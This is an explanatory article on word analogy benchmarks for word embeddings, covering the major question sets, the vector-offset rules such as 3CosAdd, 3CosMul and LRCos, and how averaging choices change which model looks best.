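# Word analogy tests for embeddings: what vector-offset accuracy measures, and how static and contextual embeddings compare

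## Word vectors and the question sets that test them

A word analogy test measures how well a set of word vectors reflects the relations between words. A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents one word and is learned from a large amount of text. In the test, a program receives three words, as in "man is to woman as king is to ...", does arithmetic on their vectors and returns the word whose vector is nearest to the result. The correct answer here is *queen*. Accuracy is the share of correct answers over thousands of such questions.

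Researchers have used the test widely since 2013, partly because it lets them compare vectors without building a translation system or a search engine. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new vectors on more recent text to include words like *covid*, and reported 71.8% and 59.4% on two question sets from 2013. The meaning of those percentages depends on the questions, which cover a narrower range than the word "analogy" suggests.

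### From text to vectors

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who has never met the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and has seen spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is; another name is water spinach.)

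A program can make the same guess by counting. For every occurrence of a word it looks at a window of, say, four words on either side and tallies the neighbours. These are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |

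Each row is already a simple word vector. To compare two rows, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The top half multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products; the bottom half divides by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the three columns above, *digital* and *information* have a cosine of 0.996, while *cherry* and *information* have a cosine of 0.018. *Cherry* and *strawberry* have a cosine above 0.99 even though the *pie* count for *cherry* is seven times as large, because the cosine ignores length and compares only the proportions within each row.

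In practice, a count vector has one column for every word in the vocabulary, often between 10,000 and 50,000, and most entries are zero. Raw counts also give too much weight to words that appear near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects this by replacing each count with the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Two other methods, skip-gram and GloVe, produce short vectors with almost no zeros. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced skip-gram in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* and released it as part of the word2vec software. It goes through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words around it. GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from the table of counts and fits the vectors so that the dot product of two word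 vectors approximates the logarithm of how often the words occur together.

Skip-gram and GloVe both produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. *Mouse* has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. A model such as BERT produces contextual embeddings, computing a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the surrounding sentence, so the two senses of *mouse* can have different vectors. Analogy questions consist of words without sentences, which suits static embeddings, but testing a contextual model requires first deriving one vector per word from it.

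### The parallelogram

The arithmetic used in word analogy tests predates word vectors. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people hold concepts in memory as points in a space, and that "a is to a\* as b is to b\*" is true when the offset a\* − a has the same length and direction as b\* − b. The four points then form a parallelogram. Given the first three, the ideal answer lies at b + (a\* − a), and the closer a candidate is to that point, the more likely people should be to choose it. In their introductory example, eight kinship terms sit at the corners of a cube, and the offset from *son* to *daughter* is the same as the offset from *uncle* to *aunt*.

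For a proper test, they used an existing space of 30 mammals. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different each pair of animals was on a scale from 0 to 10, and a scaling program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances matched the ratings. Thirty-five students worked through 30 problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ___", with the options chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep (the best solution is cow). The four options lay at increasing distances from the ideal point. The students' first choice was the nearest option 70.9% of the time and the farthest under 5% of the time, whereas guessing would have given 25% for each.

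This is good evidence for the model within a small, tidy domain where the candidates are already picked out. Later work with word vectors and many more relations has had mixed results. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) found that a rule that looks for words close to one of the given terms predicts the full spread of people's answers better than the parallelogram does. But in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) found that the answers people rate as good analogies fit the parallelogram better.

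Computational work on analogies also began with multiple choice. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* uses 374 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, in which the solver sees a pair such as *mason : stone* and must pick *carpenter : wood* from five candidates. Open-ended questions are much harder because any word in the vocabulary can be the answer.

### The first open questions: the MSR set

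In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig of Microsoft Research reported that the vectors for two pairs of words with the same relation can form a rough parallelogram. The offset from *apples* to *apple* was roughly the offset from *cars* to *car*, and king − man + woman landed very close to *queen*. The vectors came from a recurrent neural network trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, and nobody had designed them to have this structure.

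To find out how regular this was, they wrote what people now call the MSR set, 8,000 questions about English word forms. They ran a part-of-speech tagger over 267 million words of newspaper text and took the 100 most frequent comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base-form verbs. Each of the 100 words then met five others from its own category at random, and every question appears in both directions: if the set has "see is to saw as return is to ...", it also has "saw is to see as returned is to ...". That makes 1,000 questions for each of eight patterns:

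- adjectives: *good : better*, *good : best* and *better : best*
- nouns: *year : years* and *city : city's*
- verbs: *see : saw*, *see : sees* and *saw : sees*

The largest vectors, which combined several networks and had 1,600 numbers per word, produced the right word for 39.6% of the questions. Random guessing from the 82,000-word vocabulary would get a small fraction of a percent. Vectors with 80 numbers scored 16.2%, and an older count-based method, latent semantic analysis, scored at most 16.5% on the same text. The 1,600-number vectors solved 62.2% of the verb questions, 29.2% of the noun questions and 23.9% of the adjective questions. All of these questions test the inflection of very common words, so the scores don't show whether offsets capture meaning.

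### Ranking pairs: SemEval-2012 Task 2

To test meaning, Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft used an existing dataset from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams work on the same language problem. The dataset, from Task 2 of SemEval-2012, has 79 narrowly defined relations, 69 of them for testing. They include contraries (*old : young*), cause and effect (*joke : laughter*), and a sign and what it signifies (*siren : danger*). Each relation comes with three or four example pairs.

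The program gets model pairs and must rank further word pairs by how well they exemplify the same relation. For the model pair *clothing : shirt* and the candidate *dish : bowl*, it computes dish − clothing + shirt and measures the cosine between the result and *bowl*. It repeats this for each model pair and averages the cosines. The score is the rank correlation between the program's order and the reference order, which is 1 if the two agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The best vectors reached 0.275, against 0.230 for the best earlier system. That was a real advance, since nobody had tuned the vectors for the task, but 0.275 is still a weak correlation, and the offsets left most of the ordering unexplained on these broader relations of meaning.

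Ranking given pairs avoids difficulties of the open format, because the model doesn't have to search the vocabulary and can't be marked wrong for answering with a synonym. But the result is a correlation, which is harder to understand than "40% correct", and the open questions became the standard.

### The Google set

The best-known open questions are those of Mikolov and colleagues at Google, in the paper that introduced skip-gram. Their set has 8,869 semantic questions, about meaning or facts of the world, and 10,675 syntactic questions, about word form. The authors made lists of word pairs by hand, one list for each of 14 relations, and joined the pairs two at a time into questions. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, gives the number of questions in each category:

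| Relation | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | | |
| All capital cities | Astana : Kazakhstan, Harare : Zimbabwe | 4,524 |
| City in state | Chicago : Illinois, Stockton : California | 2,467 |
| Currency | Angola : kwanza, Iran : rial | 866 |
| Common capital cities | Athens : Greece, Oslo : Norway | 506 |
| Man–woman | brother : sister, grandson : granddaughter | 506 |
| **Syntactic** | | |
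| Nationality adjective | Switzerland : Swiss, Cambodia : Cambodian | 1,599 |
| Past tense | walking : walked, swimming : swam | 1,560 |
| Plural noun | mouse : mice, dollar : dollars | 1,332 |
| Comparative | great : greater, tough : tougher | 1,332 |
| Superlative | easy : easiest, lucky : luckiest | 1,122 |
| Present participle | think : thinking, read : reading | 1,056 |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently, rapid : rapidly | 992 |
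| Third-person verb | work : works, speak : speaks | 870 |
| Opposite | possibly : impossibly, ethical : unethical | 812 |

A list of n word pairs can yield n × (n − 1) analogy questions, because each pair can serve as the example for every other. Twenty-three pairs are enough for 506 questions. The list of 68 large American cities and their states could have produced 4,556, and the test uses about 2,500 of them, chosen at random. Because the questions reuse the same pairs, they are far from independent. In a category of 23 pairs, each pair appears in 44 of the 506 questions, so one word with a poor vector can cause errors on almost 9% of the category.

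An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the listed word. A program that completes "apparent is to apparently as rapid is to ..." with *quickly* scores zero, just as it would with an unrelated word. Mikolov and colleagues knew this was harsh. They printed a sample of answers they considered quite good and noted that exact matching would score it at only about 60%. They also thought a perfect score was probably out of reach, since their vectors had no information about how words are spelled, but they expected accuracy to correlate with usefulness in applications. The program may not answer with any of the three words in the question, and the set contains only single words, so *New York* is absent. If a program lacks vectors for some of the words, its score also depends on whether those questions count.

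The usual summary figure is the share of correct answers among all the questions, or among all the semantic or all the syntactic ones. Larger categories therefore count for more, and the sizes in the table are very uneven. The two capital-city categories test the same relation and together supply 5,030 of the 8,869 semantic questions, or 57%. With city-in-state and currency added, 94% of the semantic questions are about places or their currencies. The only other semantic relation is man–woman, which includes the well-known *king* and *queen* example and has 506 questions.

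Suppose a set of vectors solves 90% of the questions in both capital categories and 30% in the other three semantic ones. Its pooled semantic accuracy is 64%, while the plain average over the five categories is 54%. Real differences between categories can be larger. In one set of skip-gram vectors that Linzen tested, accuracy ranged from 13% in the worst category to 90% in the best, and the high and low scores did not follow the split between semantic and syntactic categories. The Association for Computational Linguistics wiki page *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* collects published results and warns that they may make the vectors look better than they are, and that averaging by category would lower them.

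### BATS

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to remove this imbalance. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations for each of four types:

- inflection, the grammatical forms of a word: *student : students*, *strong : stronger*, *follow : followed*
- derivation, new words from old ones: *life : lifeless*, *able : unable*, *argue : argument*
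- lexicographic relations, the kind a dictionary records: *sofa : couch*, *clean : dirty*, *car : engine*
- encyclopedic relations, facts about the world: *Athens : Greece*, *dog : bark*, *blood : red*

The reported size is 2,480 questions per relation and 99,200 in all, but 50 word pairs give only 2,450 ordered combinations of two, or 98,000 questions in all.

The Google set includes pairs like *walk : walks*, which could be two verbs or two nouns. The word-form relations in BATS exclude any word that the dictionary database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. When a question has several reasonable answers, BATS accepts them all. For example, both *mammal* and *canine* are correct as the broader term for *dog*.

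Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors on five billion words and tested them on both sets. The vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Inflection was the easiest type overall. Only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%, and scores on the lexicographic relations were low even though several answers counted as correct. Most of the gap between the two sets therefore comes from the choice of questions, and a high score on the Google set shows only that vectors handle capitals and common inflections well, not relations between words in general.

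### More than one right answer

BATS accepts several answers to a question but scores only the program's first answer. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) argue in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* that this misses part of what the vectors contain. For example, "Flu is to nausea as fever is to ..." has at least two good answers, *cough* and *light-headedness*, and a program should ideally rank both highly.

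They find three assumptions in the standard test. The first is that each question has a single right answer. The second is that the two pairs share all of their relations. The Google set has both *brother : sister* and *husband : wife*. Both go from a man to his female counterpart, but the first two are siblings and the second two are married, and an offset includes everything that separates the two words. The third is that the example pair is enough to show which relation to look for. In "apricot is to stone as trumpet is to ...", the listed answer is *mouthpiece*, but *valves* or *slide* would also fit, since a stone is merely some part of an apricot.

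To address the first problem, they suggest scores that use the whole ranking of the vocabulary. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the position of the first correct word. Mean average precision (MAP) uses every correct word. For each question, it averages the share of correct words in the ranking down to each correct word, and then averages the results over all questions. If *cough* is second in the list for *fever* and *light-headedness* is fifth, the question adds 0 to the accuracy, 1/2 to the MRR and (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45 to the MAP, before averaging over questions.

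The BMASS question set, drawn from a large medical terminology database, covers 25 relations, such as a drug and its trade name or a gene and its product. Each relation has 50 pairs, giving 61,250 questions. Five sets of vectors trained on medical abstracts averaged between 8% and 11% accuracy when only one answer counted as correct, and between 8% and 12% when all valid answers did. The single-answer rule was evidently not the main reason for the low scores, although this is a limited test of it, because about 74% of the questions have just one valid answer. Many of the terms are also phrases of several words, represented by the average of their words' vectors, which may have made them less precise.

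The ranked scores do help to explain some of the results. For one relation, between a substance and a form of it, the authors averaged over all the valid partners of the example word when they computed the offset. The accuracy of the GloVe vectors fell from 49% to 24%, while MAP and MRR stayed at 0.28. The correct words had slipped a place or two in the ranking, and accuracy treats that the same as losing them altogether. (MRR can be lower than accuracy here because it leaves the question's own words in the ranking, often at the top, and accuracy skips them.)

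Newman-Griffis and colleagues had no comparable fix for pairs that share only some of their relations. In their experiments, using several example pairs instead of one raised accuracy for some relations and lowered it for others, even though the extra pairs should average out whatever is peculiar to a single pair.

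## How the offset method picks an answer

Accuracy on these question sets depends on both the vectors and the rule that uses three of them to choose a word. Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the usual rule along with the MSR questions. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named it 3CosAdd and showed that it is equivalent to a sum of three ordinary word similarities, which helps explain why it fails on some questions and what other rules can get from the same vectors.

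### 3CosAdd on a toy vocabulary

Take "man is to woman as king is to ...", so that a is *man*, a\* is *woman* and b is *king*. Suppose that each word has only three numbers, which reflect how royal, how male and how female its contexts are. (The numbers below are invented, and the numbers in real vectors rarely have such clear meanings.)

| Word | Raw vector | Length | Unit vector | Cosine with b − a + a\* |
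|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | 0.469 |
| woman | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.520 |
| king | (6, 3, 2) | 7 | (0.86, 0.43, 0.29) | 0.961 |
| queen | (6, 2, 9) | 11 | (0.55, 0.18, 0.82) | 0.896 |
| princess | (3, 2, 6) | 7 | (0.43, 0.29, 0.86) | 0.839 |
| prince | (3, 6, 2) | 7 | (0.43, 0.86, 0.29) | 0.694 |

The program first divides each vector by its length, which gives the unit vectors in the fourth column. Without this step, *king*, with a length of 7, would affect the sum more than *man* and *woman*, which each have a length of 5. A contributor to the online thread *which vectors are used for cosine similarity in Word2Vec* explains that Gensim, a widely used Python library for word vectors, always normalises this way to match the results of the original word2vec program.

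King − man + woman is (0.86, 0.43 − 0.80 + 0.60, 0.29 − 0.60 + 0.80), or (0.86, 0.23, 0.49). No word is at exactly this point, so the program ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with the point. *King* comes first with 0.961, but the program excludes the three input words and returns the best remaining word, *queen*. With real vectors, too, the top-ranked word is usually b itself (here, *king*) if the input words are not excluded.

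### The same rule as a sum of similarities

Write x for any candidate word. When all the word vectors have length 1, the cosine that 3CosAdd maximises is

cos(x, b − a + a\*) = (x · b − x · a + x · a\*) / ‖b − a + a\*‖

The bottom half doesn't contain x. It is the same for every candidate and can't change the ranking. Each product in the top half is the dot product of two unit vectors, which is their cosine. So the rule picks the word that maximises

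cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)

In the toy vocabulary, *princess* scores 0.735 − 0.743 + 0.857, or about 0.85. *Queen* scores 0.779 − 0.636 + 0.764, or about 0.91, and dividing this by 1.011, the length of the summed vector, gives the 0.896 in the table. *Queen* scores higher because it is closer to *king* and further from *man*, even though *princess* is closer to *woman*.

In this form 3CosAdd looks for a word that resembles b and a\* and doesn't resemble a. It never compares one offset with another. Levy and Goldberg describe each word as having several aspects. *King* shares royalty with *queen* and maleness with *man*, so a good answer has to change one aspect and keep the other.

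They could inspect these aspects because they also used sparse count vectors, in which each column stands for a specific word at a specific position, up to two places before or after the target. The entries are positive PMI values, which are PMI values with negatives set to zero. Multiplying the vectors of *woman* and *queen* column by column shows which contexts the two words share. The largest products are for names of queens and other royal women that follow them, such as *Estrid*, *Ketevan* and *Nzinga*. For *Berlin* and *Canberra*, they include *embassy* two places before the city, as in "embassy in Berlin".

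### London, England, Baghdad

3CosAdd sums three terms, so one large term can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg show this with "London is to England as Baghdad is to ...", where the answer should be *Iraq*. 3CosAdd returns *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city, with both skip-gram and count vectors. The cosines below are theirs, and the two scores are calculated from them.

| Vectors | Candidate | England (a\*) | London (a) | Baghdad (b) | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
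|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Mosul | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Skip-gram | Iraq | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.631 | 0.654 | 0.737 |
| Count | Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Count | Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, since Iraq and England are both countries, but only by 0.023. *Mosul* is more similar to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is by 0.124, which gives *Mosul* the higher sum. (The paper lists *Mosul*'s skip-gram sum as 0.748, although the terms add up to 0.744. The ranking is the same either way.)

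Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides instead:

cos(x, b) · cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + ε)

with ε = 0.001 to prevent division by zero. This is the same as adding and subtracting the logarithms of the cosines, so what counts is the ratio between two similarities rather than their difference. Iraq's cosine with *England* is 1.18 times Mosul's, and its smaller cosine with *London* is worth another factor of 1.08. Together they make 1.28, which beats Mosul's advantage of 1.20 on *Baghdad*.

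The skip-gram part of this example comes with a complication. A product of cosines only makes sense if none of them is negative, because two negative similarities would multiply to a positive score. Count vectors have no negative entries and so no negative cosines. For skip-gram, a footnote in the paper prescribes a rescaling, which replaces every cosine c with (c + 1)/2 before the multiplication. But the published scores of 0.736 for *Iraq* and 0.691 for *Mosul* follow from the raw cosines. With the rescaling the result flips:

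- Mosul: 0.5650 × 0.8775 / 0.5715 = 0.868
- Iraq: 0.5765 × 0.8155 / 0.5660 = 0.831

Rescaling moves small cosines towards 0.5, which brings the ratios between them closer to 1. Iraq's combined advantage on *England* and *London* shrinks from 1.28 to 1.03, while Mosul's advantage on *Baghdad* shrinks only from 1.20 to 1.08.

An independent run supports this. On the programming site Stack Overflow, bee2502 asked in *gensim word2vec semantic similarity* how gensim's versions of the two rules differ, and quoted a result that ranked *Iraq* first. In kampta's reply, which used vectors trained on Google News, 3CosMul still put *Mosul* first by 0.854 to 0.851, a much narrower lead than 0.563 to 0.518 under 3CosAdd. The 3CosMul scores fit the rescaled formula. Working back from them gives cosines with *London* of about 0.185 for *Mosul* and 0.133 for *Iraq*. With the raw cosines, 3CosMul would have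 put *Iraq* first, by about 0.75 to 0.45.

So for skip-gram, the rescaled 3CosMul corrects 3CosAdd less than the worked example suggests. When a cosine c is small, the logarithm of 1 + c is close to c, so the rule treats small similarities almost as 3CosAdd does and only shrinks the large ones.

### How much the product helps

Levy and Goldberg trained both kinds of vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a window of two words on either side and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. The skip-gram vectors had 600 numbers each. They tested three rules, including PairDirection, which compares only the directions of the two offsets:

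| Rule | Vectors | MSR | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | Skip-gram | 54.0% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 3CosAdd | Count | 29.0% | 45.1% | 38.5% |
| 3CosMul | Skip-gram | 59.1% | 66.7% | 38.7% |
| 3CosMul | Count | 56.8% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| PairDirection | Skip-gram | 9.3% | 14.5% | 44.8% |
| PairDirection | Count | 0.7% | 0.8% | 45.2% |

The SemEval column gives accuracy averaged over the relations, not the rank correlation reported earlier. On the two open question sets, 3CosMul adds 4 to 5 points for skip-gram and 23 to 28 points for count vectors. The rescaling probably accounts for some of that gap, though Levy and Goldberg also argue that count vectors suffer more from unbalanced sums because they represent each aspect with a different set of columns with different weights.

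Under 3CosAdd, skip-gram appeared to have learned regularities that the co-occurrence counts lacked. When the retrieval rule is changed to 3CosMul, the two score about the same, and Levy and Goldberg conclude that the regularities were already present in the counts and that skip-gram preserves them.

Most later work also finds that 3CosMul does better than 3CosAdd, though the size of the gain varies. Linzen measured an average advantage of 3 points on skip-gram vectors. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reports only 3CosMul results because that rule consistently did better in its experiments. But Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, found no gain for older static vectors on BATS. GloVe scored 34.8% with 3CosAdd and 34.5% with 3CosMul, and word2vec fell from 32.3% to 31.0%. For GloVe,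 3CosMul raised accuracy on inflection from 72.0% to 77.0% but lowered it on lexicographic relations from 6.0% to 1.7%. The formula they print doesn't rescale the cosines, so negative values may have caused some of the losses.

### Why direction alone fails, except on SemEval

PairDirection applies the idea of parallel offsets most literally. It picks the x that maximises cos(x − b, a\* − a), so the offset from b to x should point in the same direction as the offset from a to a\*, regardless of length. Yet it solves 14.5% of the Google questions with skip-gram vectors and under 1% with count vectors. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) call the rule PairDistance and report 28.6% accuracy with their skip-gram vectors on the same questions, compared with 75.1% for 3CosAdd.

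Written out for unit vectors, the score is

( [cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a)] − [cos(b, a\*) − cos(b, a)] ) / ( ‖x − b‖ · ‖a\* − a‖ )

The term containing b and the length of a\* − a are the same for every candidate, so the numerator varies only with how much more x resembles *woman* than *man*. Similarity to *king* affects only the denominator, through the distance ‖x − b‖, which is about 1.41 for a word unrelated to *king* and 0.77 for a word whose cosine with *king* is 0.7. Even a strong resemblance to *king* therefore doesn't quite double the score, and a strongly female word with no connection to royalty can easily win. The 190,000-word vocabulary contains many such words. Levy and Goldberg write that the rule is likely to find something feminine, but not necessarily something royal.

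SemEval doesn't have this difficulty, because its candidates are complete pairs whose words are already related. The method only has to judge the kind of relation, and direction is more informative for that than the sum of similarities. PairDirection scores about 45%, compared with 38.5% for 3CosAdd.

The original SemEval results also came from PairDirection. Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft describe 3CosAdd, the cosine with the completed sum, in their paper, but Levy and Goldberg repeated the experiment, wrote to them and established that they had used it only for the MSR questions. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), covered in the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), later used the PairDirection measure to train models on analogies, so that the offsets of matching pairs would point the same way.

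### Two averages, two winners

In the pooled Google score under 3CosMul, count vectors beat skip-gram by 68.2% to 66.7%. Levy and Goldberg also give the accuracy for each of the 14 categories. Here they are with the number of questions in each, ordered from the count vectors' largest lead to skip-gram's:

| Relation | Questions | Skip-gram | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital cities | 4,524 | 77.6% | 92.7% |
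| Common capital cities | 506 | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| City in state | 2,467 | 57.0% | 64.7% |
| Superlative | 1,122 | 56.7% | 63.5% |
| Plural noun | 1,332 | 72.2% | 76.1% |
| Present participle | 1,056 | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| Nationality adjective | 1,599 | 89.4% | 90.6% |
| Currency | 866 | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Opposite | 812 | 37.1% | 28.9% |
| Comparative | 1,332 | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| Adjective to adverb | 992 | 24.3% | 14.0% |
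| Third-person verb | 870 | 71.2% | 55.8% |
| Man–woman | 506 | 76.5% | 60.1% |
| Past tense | 1,560 | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| **Average of the 14 categories** | | **63.0%** | **60.6%** |

Skip-gram and count vectors each win seven categories. Skip-gram leads by 2.4 points when accuracy is averaged over categories, but trails by 1.5 points when it is pooled over all questions. The reversal comes from the category covering all capital cities, where count vectors answer about 680 more questions correctly than skip-gram. Their lead over the whole set is only about 290 questions, so skip-gram would also have the higher pooled score without that category.

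Neither average is the correct one, and the breakdown is more informative than either because it shows that the count vectors are strong on geography and the skip-gram vectors on verbs. On the MSR set, skip-gram also leads on verbs, 69.9% to 53.0%, while the count vectors lead on nouns and adjectives.

The two kinds of vectors also get some different questions right. Over both sets, 53.6% of the questions were right with both, 11.1% only with skip-gram and 11.6% only with the counts. Choosing the correct answer whenever either kind gave one would reach 77.8% on the Google set. For verbs, the program is more than ten times as likely with either kind to return the right verb in the wrong form as the right form of the wrong verb. Levy and Goldberg suggest that a few common words, such as *will* before *walk* or *is* before *walking*, provide most of the evidence about a verb's form, while many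 more contexts indicate its meaning.

### Learning the relation from many pairs

All the rules so far work from a single example pair. Drozd and colleagues point out that *Queen* is also a rock band, so the offset from *king* to *queen* includes musical contexts that have nothing to do with gender. Words with several meanings cause even stranger errors. Given "crow is to murder" as the example and asked for the group name of fish, the program answered *killing* instead of *school*. Given "lion is to pride", it answered *ambition* for birds instead of *flock*.

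The simplest repair is to average. 3CosAvg computes the offset for each of n known pairs, takes the mean, and adds it to b:

answer = the x that maximises cos(x, b + (1/n) Σ (aᵢ\* − aᵢ))

Despite its simplicity this is, in the words of *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017), "a remarkably strong baseline".

LRCos, the other rule that Drozd and colleagues propose, gives up the offset altogether. It turns "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" into "which word belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is closest to France?" Suppose that the known pairs are countries and their capitals. The program trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, to recognise capitals. The capitals in the known pairs serve as positive examples, and the countries, together with an equal number of random words, as negative ones. The score of a candidate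 is

P(x belongs to the target class) × cos(x, b)

and the highest score wins. In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020), this classification of the target word is what separates LRCos from 3CosAvg, which has no such filter.

To test the rules, Drozd and colleagues trained vectors on about five billion words of English. Besides skip-gram and GloVe they used SVD vectors, which come from compressing a table of positive PMI values into 1,000 columns. They held out one or two pairs at a time and learned the relation from the rest. These are the results on the Google set, first pooled and then averaged over the categories:

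| Vectors | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 58.1% / 49.4% | 59.7% / 54.0% | 74.6% / 72.6% |
| GloVe | 79.6% / 67.8% | 79.1% / 74.2% | 73.7% / 70.9% |
| Skip-gram | 75.1% / 66.6% | 80.3% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 78.0% |

GloVe leads SVD by more than 21 points on the pooled score under 3CosAdd but is slightly behind under LRCos. The SVD vectors therefore contained much of the information that their 3CosAdd score suggested they lacked. For GloVe, LRCos lowers the pooled score but raises the category average.

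The more varied relations of BATS show where the extra information sits. For skip-gram:

| Relation type | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivation | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

3CosAvg is a fairer baseline for LRCos than 3CosAdd, because 3CosAvg and LRCos both use 48 example pairs and 3CosAdd uses one. On derivation, averaging out the noise of single pairs gains 4 points, and scoring by class membership and similarity instead of an offset gains 30 more. Evidently, skip-gram vectors mark words like *madness* and *sadness* as members of a class and place each near its adjective, but have no common offset that leads reliably from one to the other.

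That explanation also predicts that LRCos should struggle with synonyms, which have no coherent target class. *Cry*, *automobile* and *faithful* have nothing in common except that each is a synonym of something, and the lexicographic scores stay low. Some of the gains on other relations may be slightly inflated. In the relation between a famous person and an occupation, several people share an answer, such as *philosopher*, so the held-out answer can also be among the classifier's positive examples. Accuracy on that relation rose from 10.6% to 52.0% with SVD vectors.

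LRCos often finds the right form of the wrong word, such as *ensures* instead of *maintains*, when the classifier outweighs the similarity. The margins are thin, as with Johnny Depp's occupation, where *screenwriter* scored 0.36 and *actor* scored 0.35.

LRCos has an even larger advantage in Russian, where a noun has many case forms with similar vectors. On six case relations with SVD vectors, accuracy was 18.0% with 3CosAdd, 19.2% with 3CosAvg and 43.1% with LRCos. Accuracy on the Russian relations levelled off after about 50 example pairs. Longer vectors often didn't help 3CosAdd or made it slightly worse, while LRCos kept improving. Drozd and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions act as noise in a cosine, whereas a classifier can give irrelevant dimensions a weight near zero.

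They infer that a low score with 3CosAdd doesn't prove that the vectors lack a relation, only that this rule can't find it. They also concede that a trained classifier might be too good at ignoring noise to make a fair benchmark. No rule is neutral, and the choice of rule can change which model ranks first. When Mahajan and colleagues tested 13 models on BATS, OpenAI's embedding model ADA-002 scored highest with 3CosAdd, at 41.2%. With LRCos it fell to 37.5%, behind word2vec (46.1%) and GloVe (48.8%), and Google's PaLM2 embedding model ranked first at 53.4%. A likely reason for ADA-002's drop is that even random pairs of words have a high cosine in that model, so the similarity half of the LRCos score hardly separates the candidates.

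## What the accuracy mixes together

A program can answer an analogy question correctly even if the two offsets aren't parallel. If the step from *man* to *woman* matches the step from *king* to *queen*, then king − man + woman should lead to *queen*. But *queen* is already one of the words most similar to *king*, and the test doesn't allow *king* itself as an answer, so a program could also reach *queen* with little help from *man* and *woman*. The accuracy score includes both kinds of correct answer.

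### Answering without the example pair

Linzen measured how often this happens by taking away parts of the question. The test used the Google questions and skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. Besides 3CosAdd, it included three rules that can't solve an analogy in the intended way, because they ignore the offset or reverse it. Like 3CosAdd, they may not return an input word. Given "cat is to cats as dog is to ...", they work like this:

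- Only-b returns the word most similar to b, so it looks at *dog* and nothing else.
- Ignore-a returns the word most similar to a\* + b, that is, to *cats* and *dog* together.
- Add-opposite subtracts the offset instead of adding it, so it moves away from the plural.

Overall, 3CosAdd scored 60%, Ignore-a 31% and Only-b 24%. But on plurals, Only-b scored 70%, and even Add-opposite scored 45%. The nearest neighbour of a singular noun is usually its plural, so a high score on plurals mostly shows that the two forms have similar vectors. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, such as *easy : easiest*, so correct answers there depend much more on the offset.

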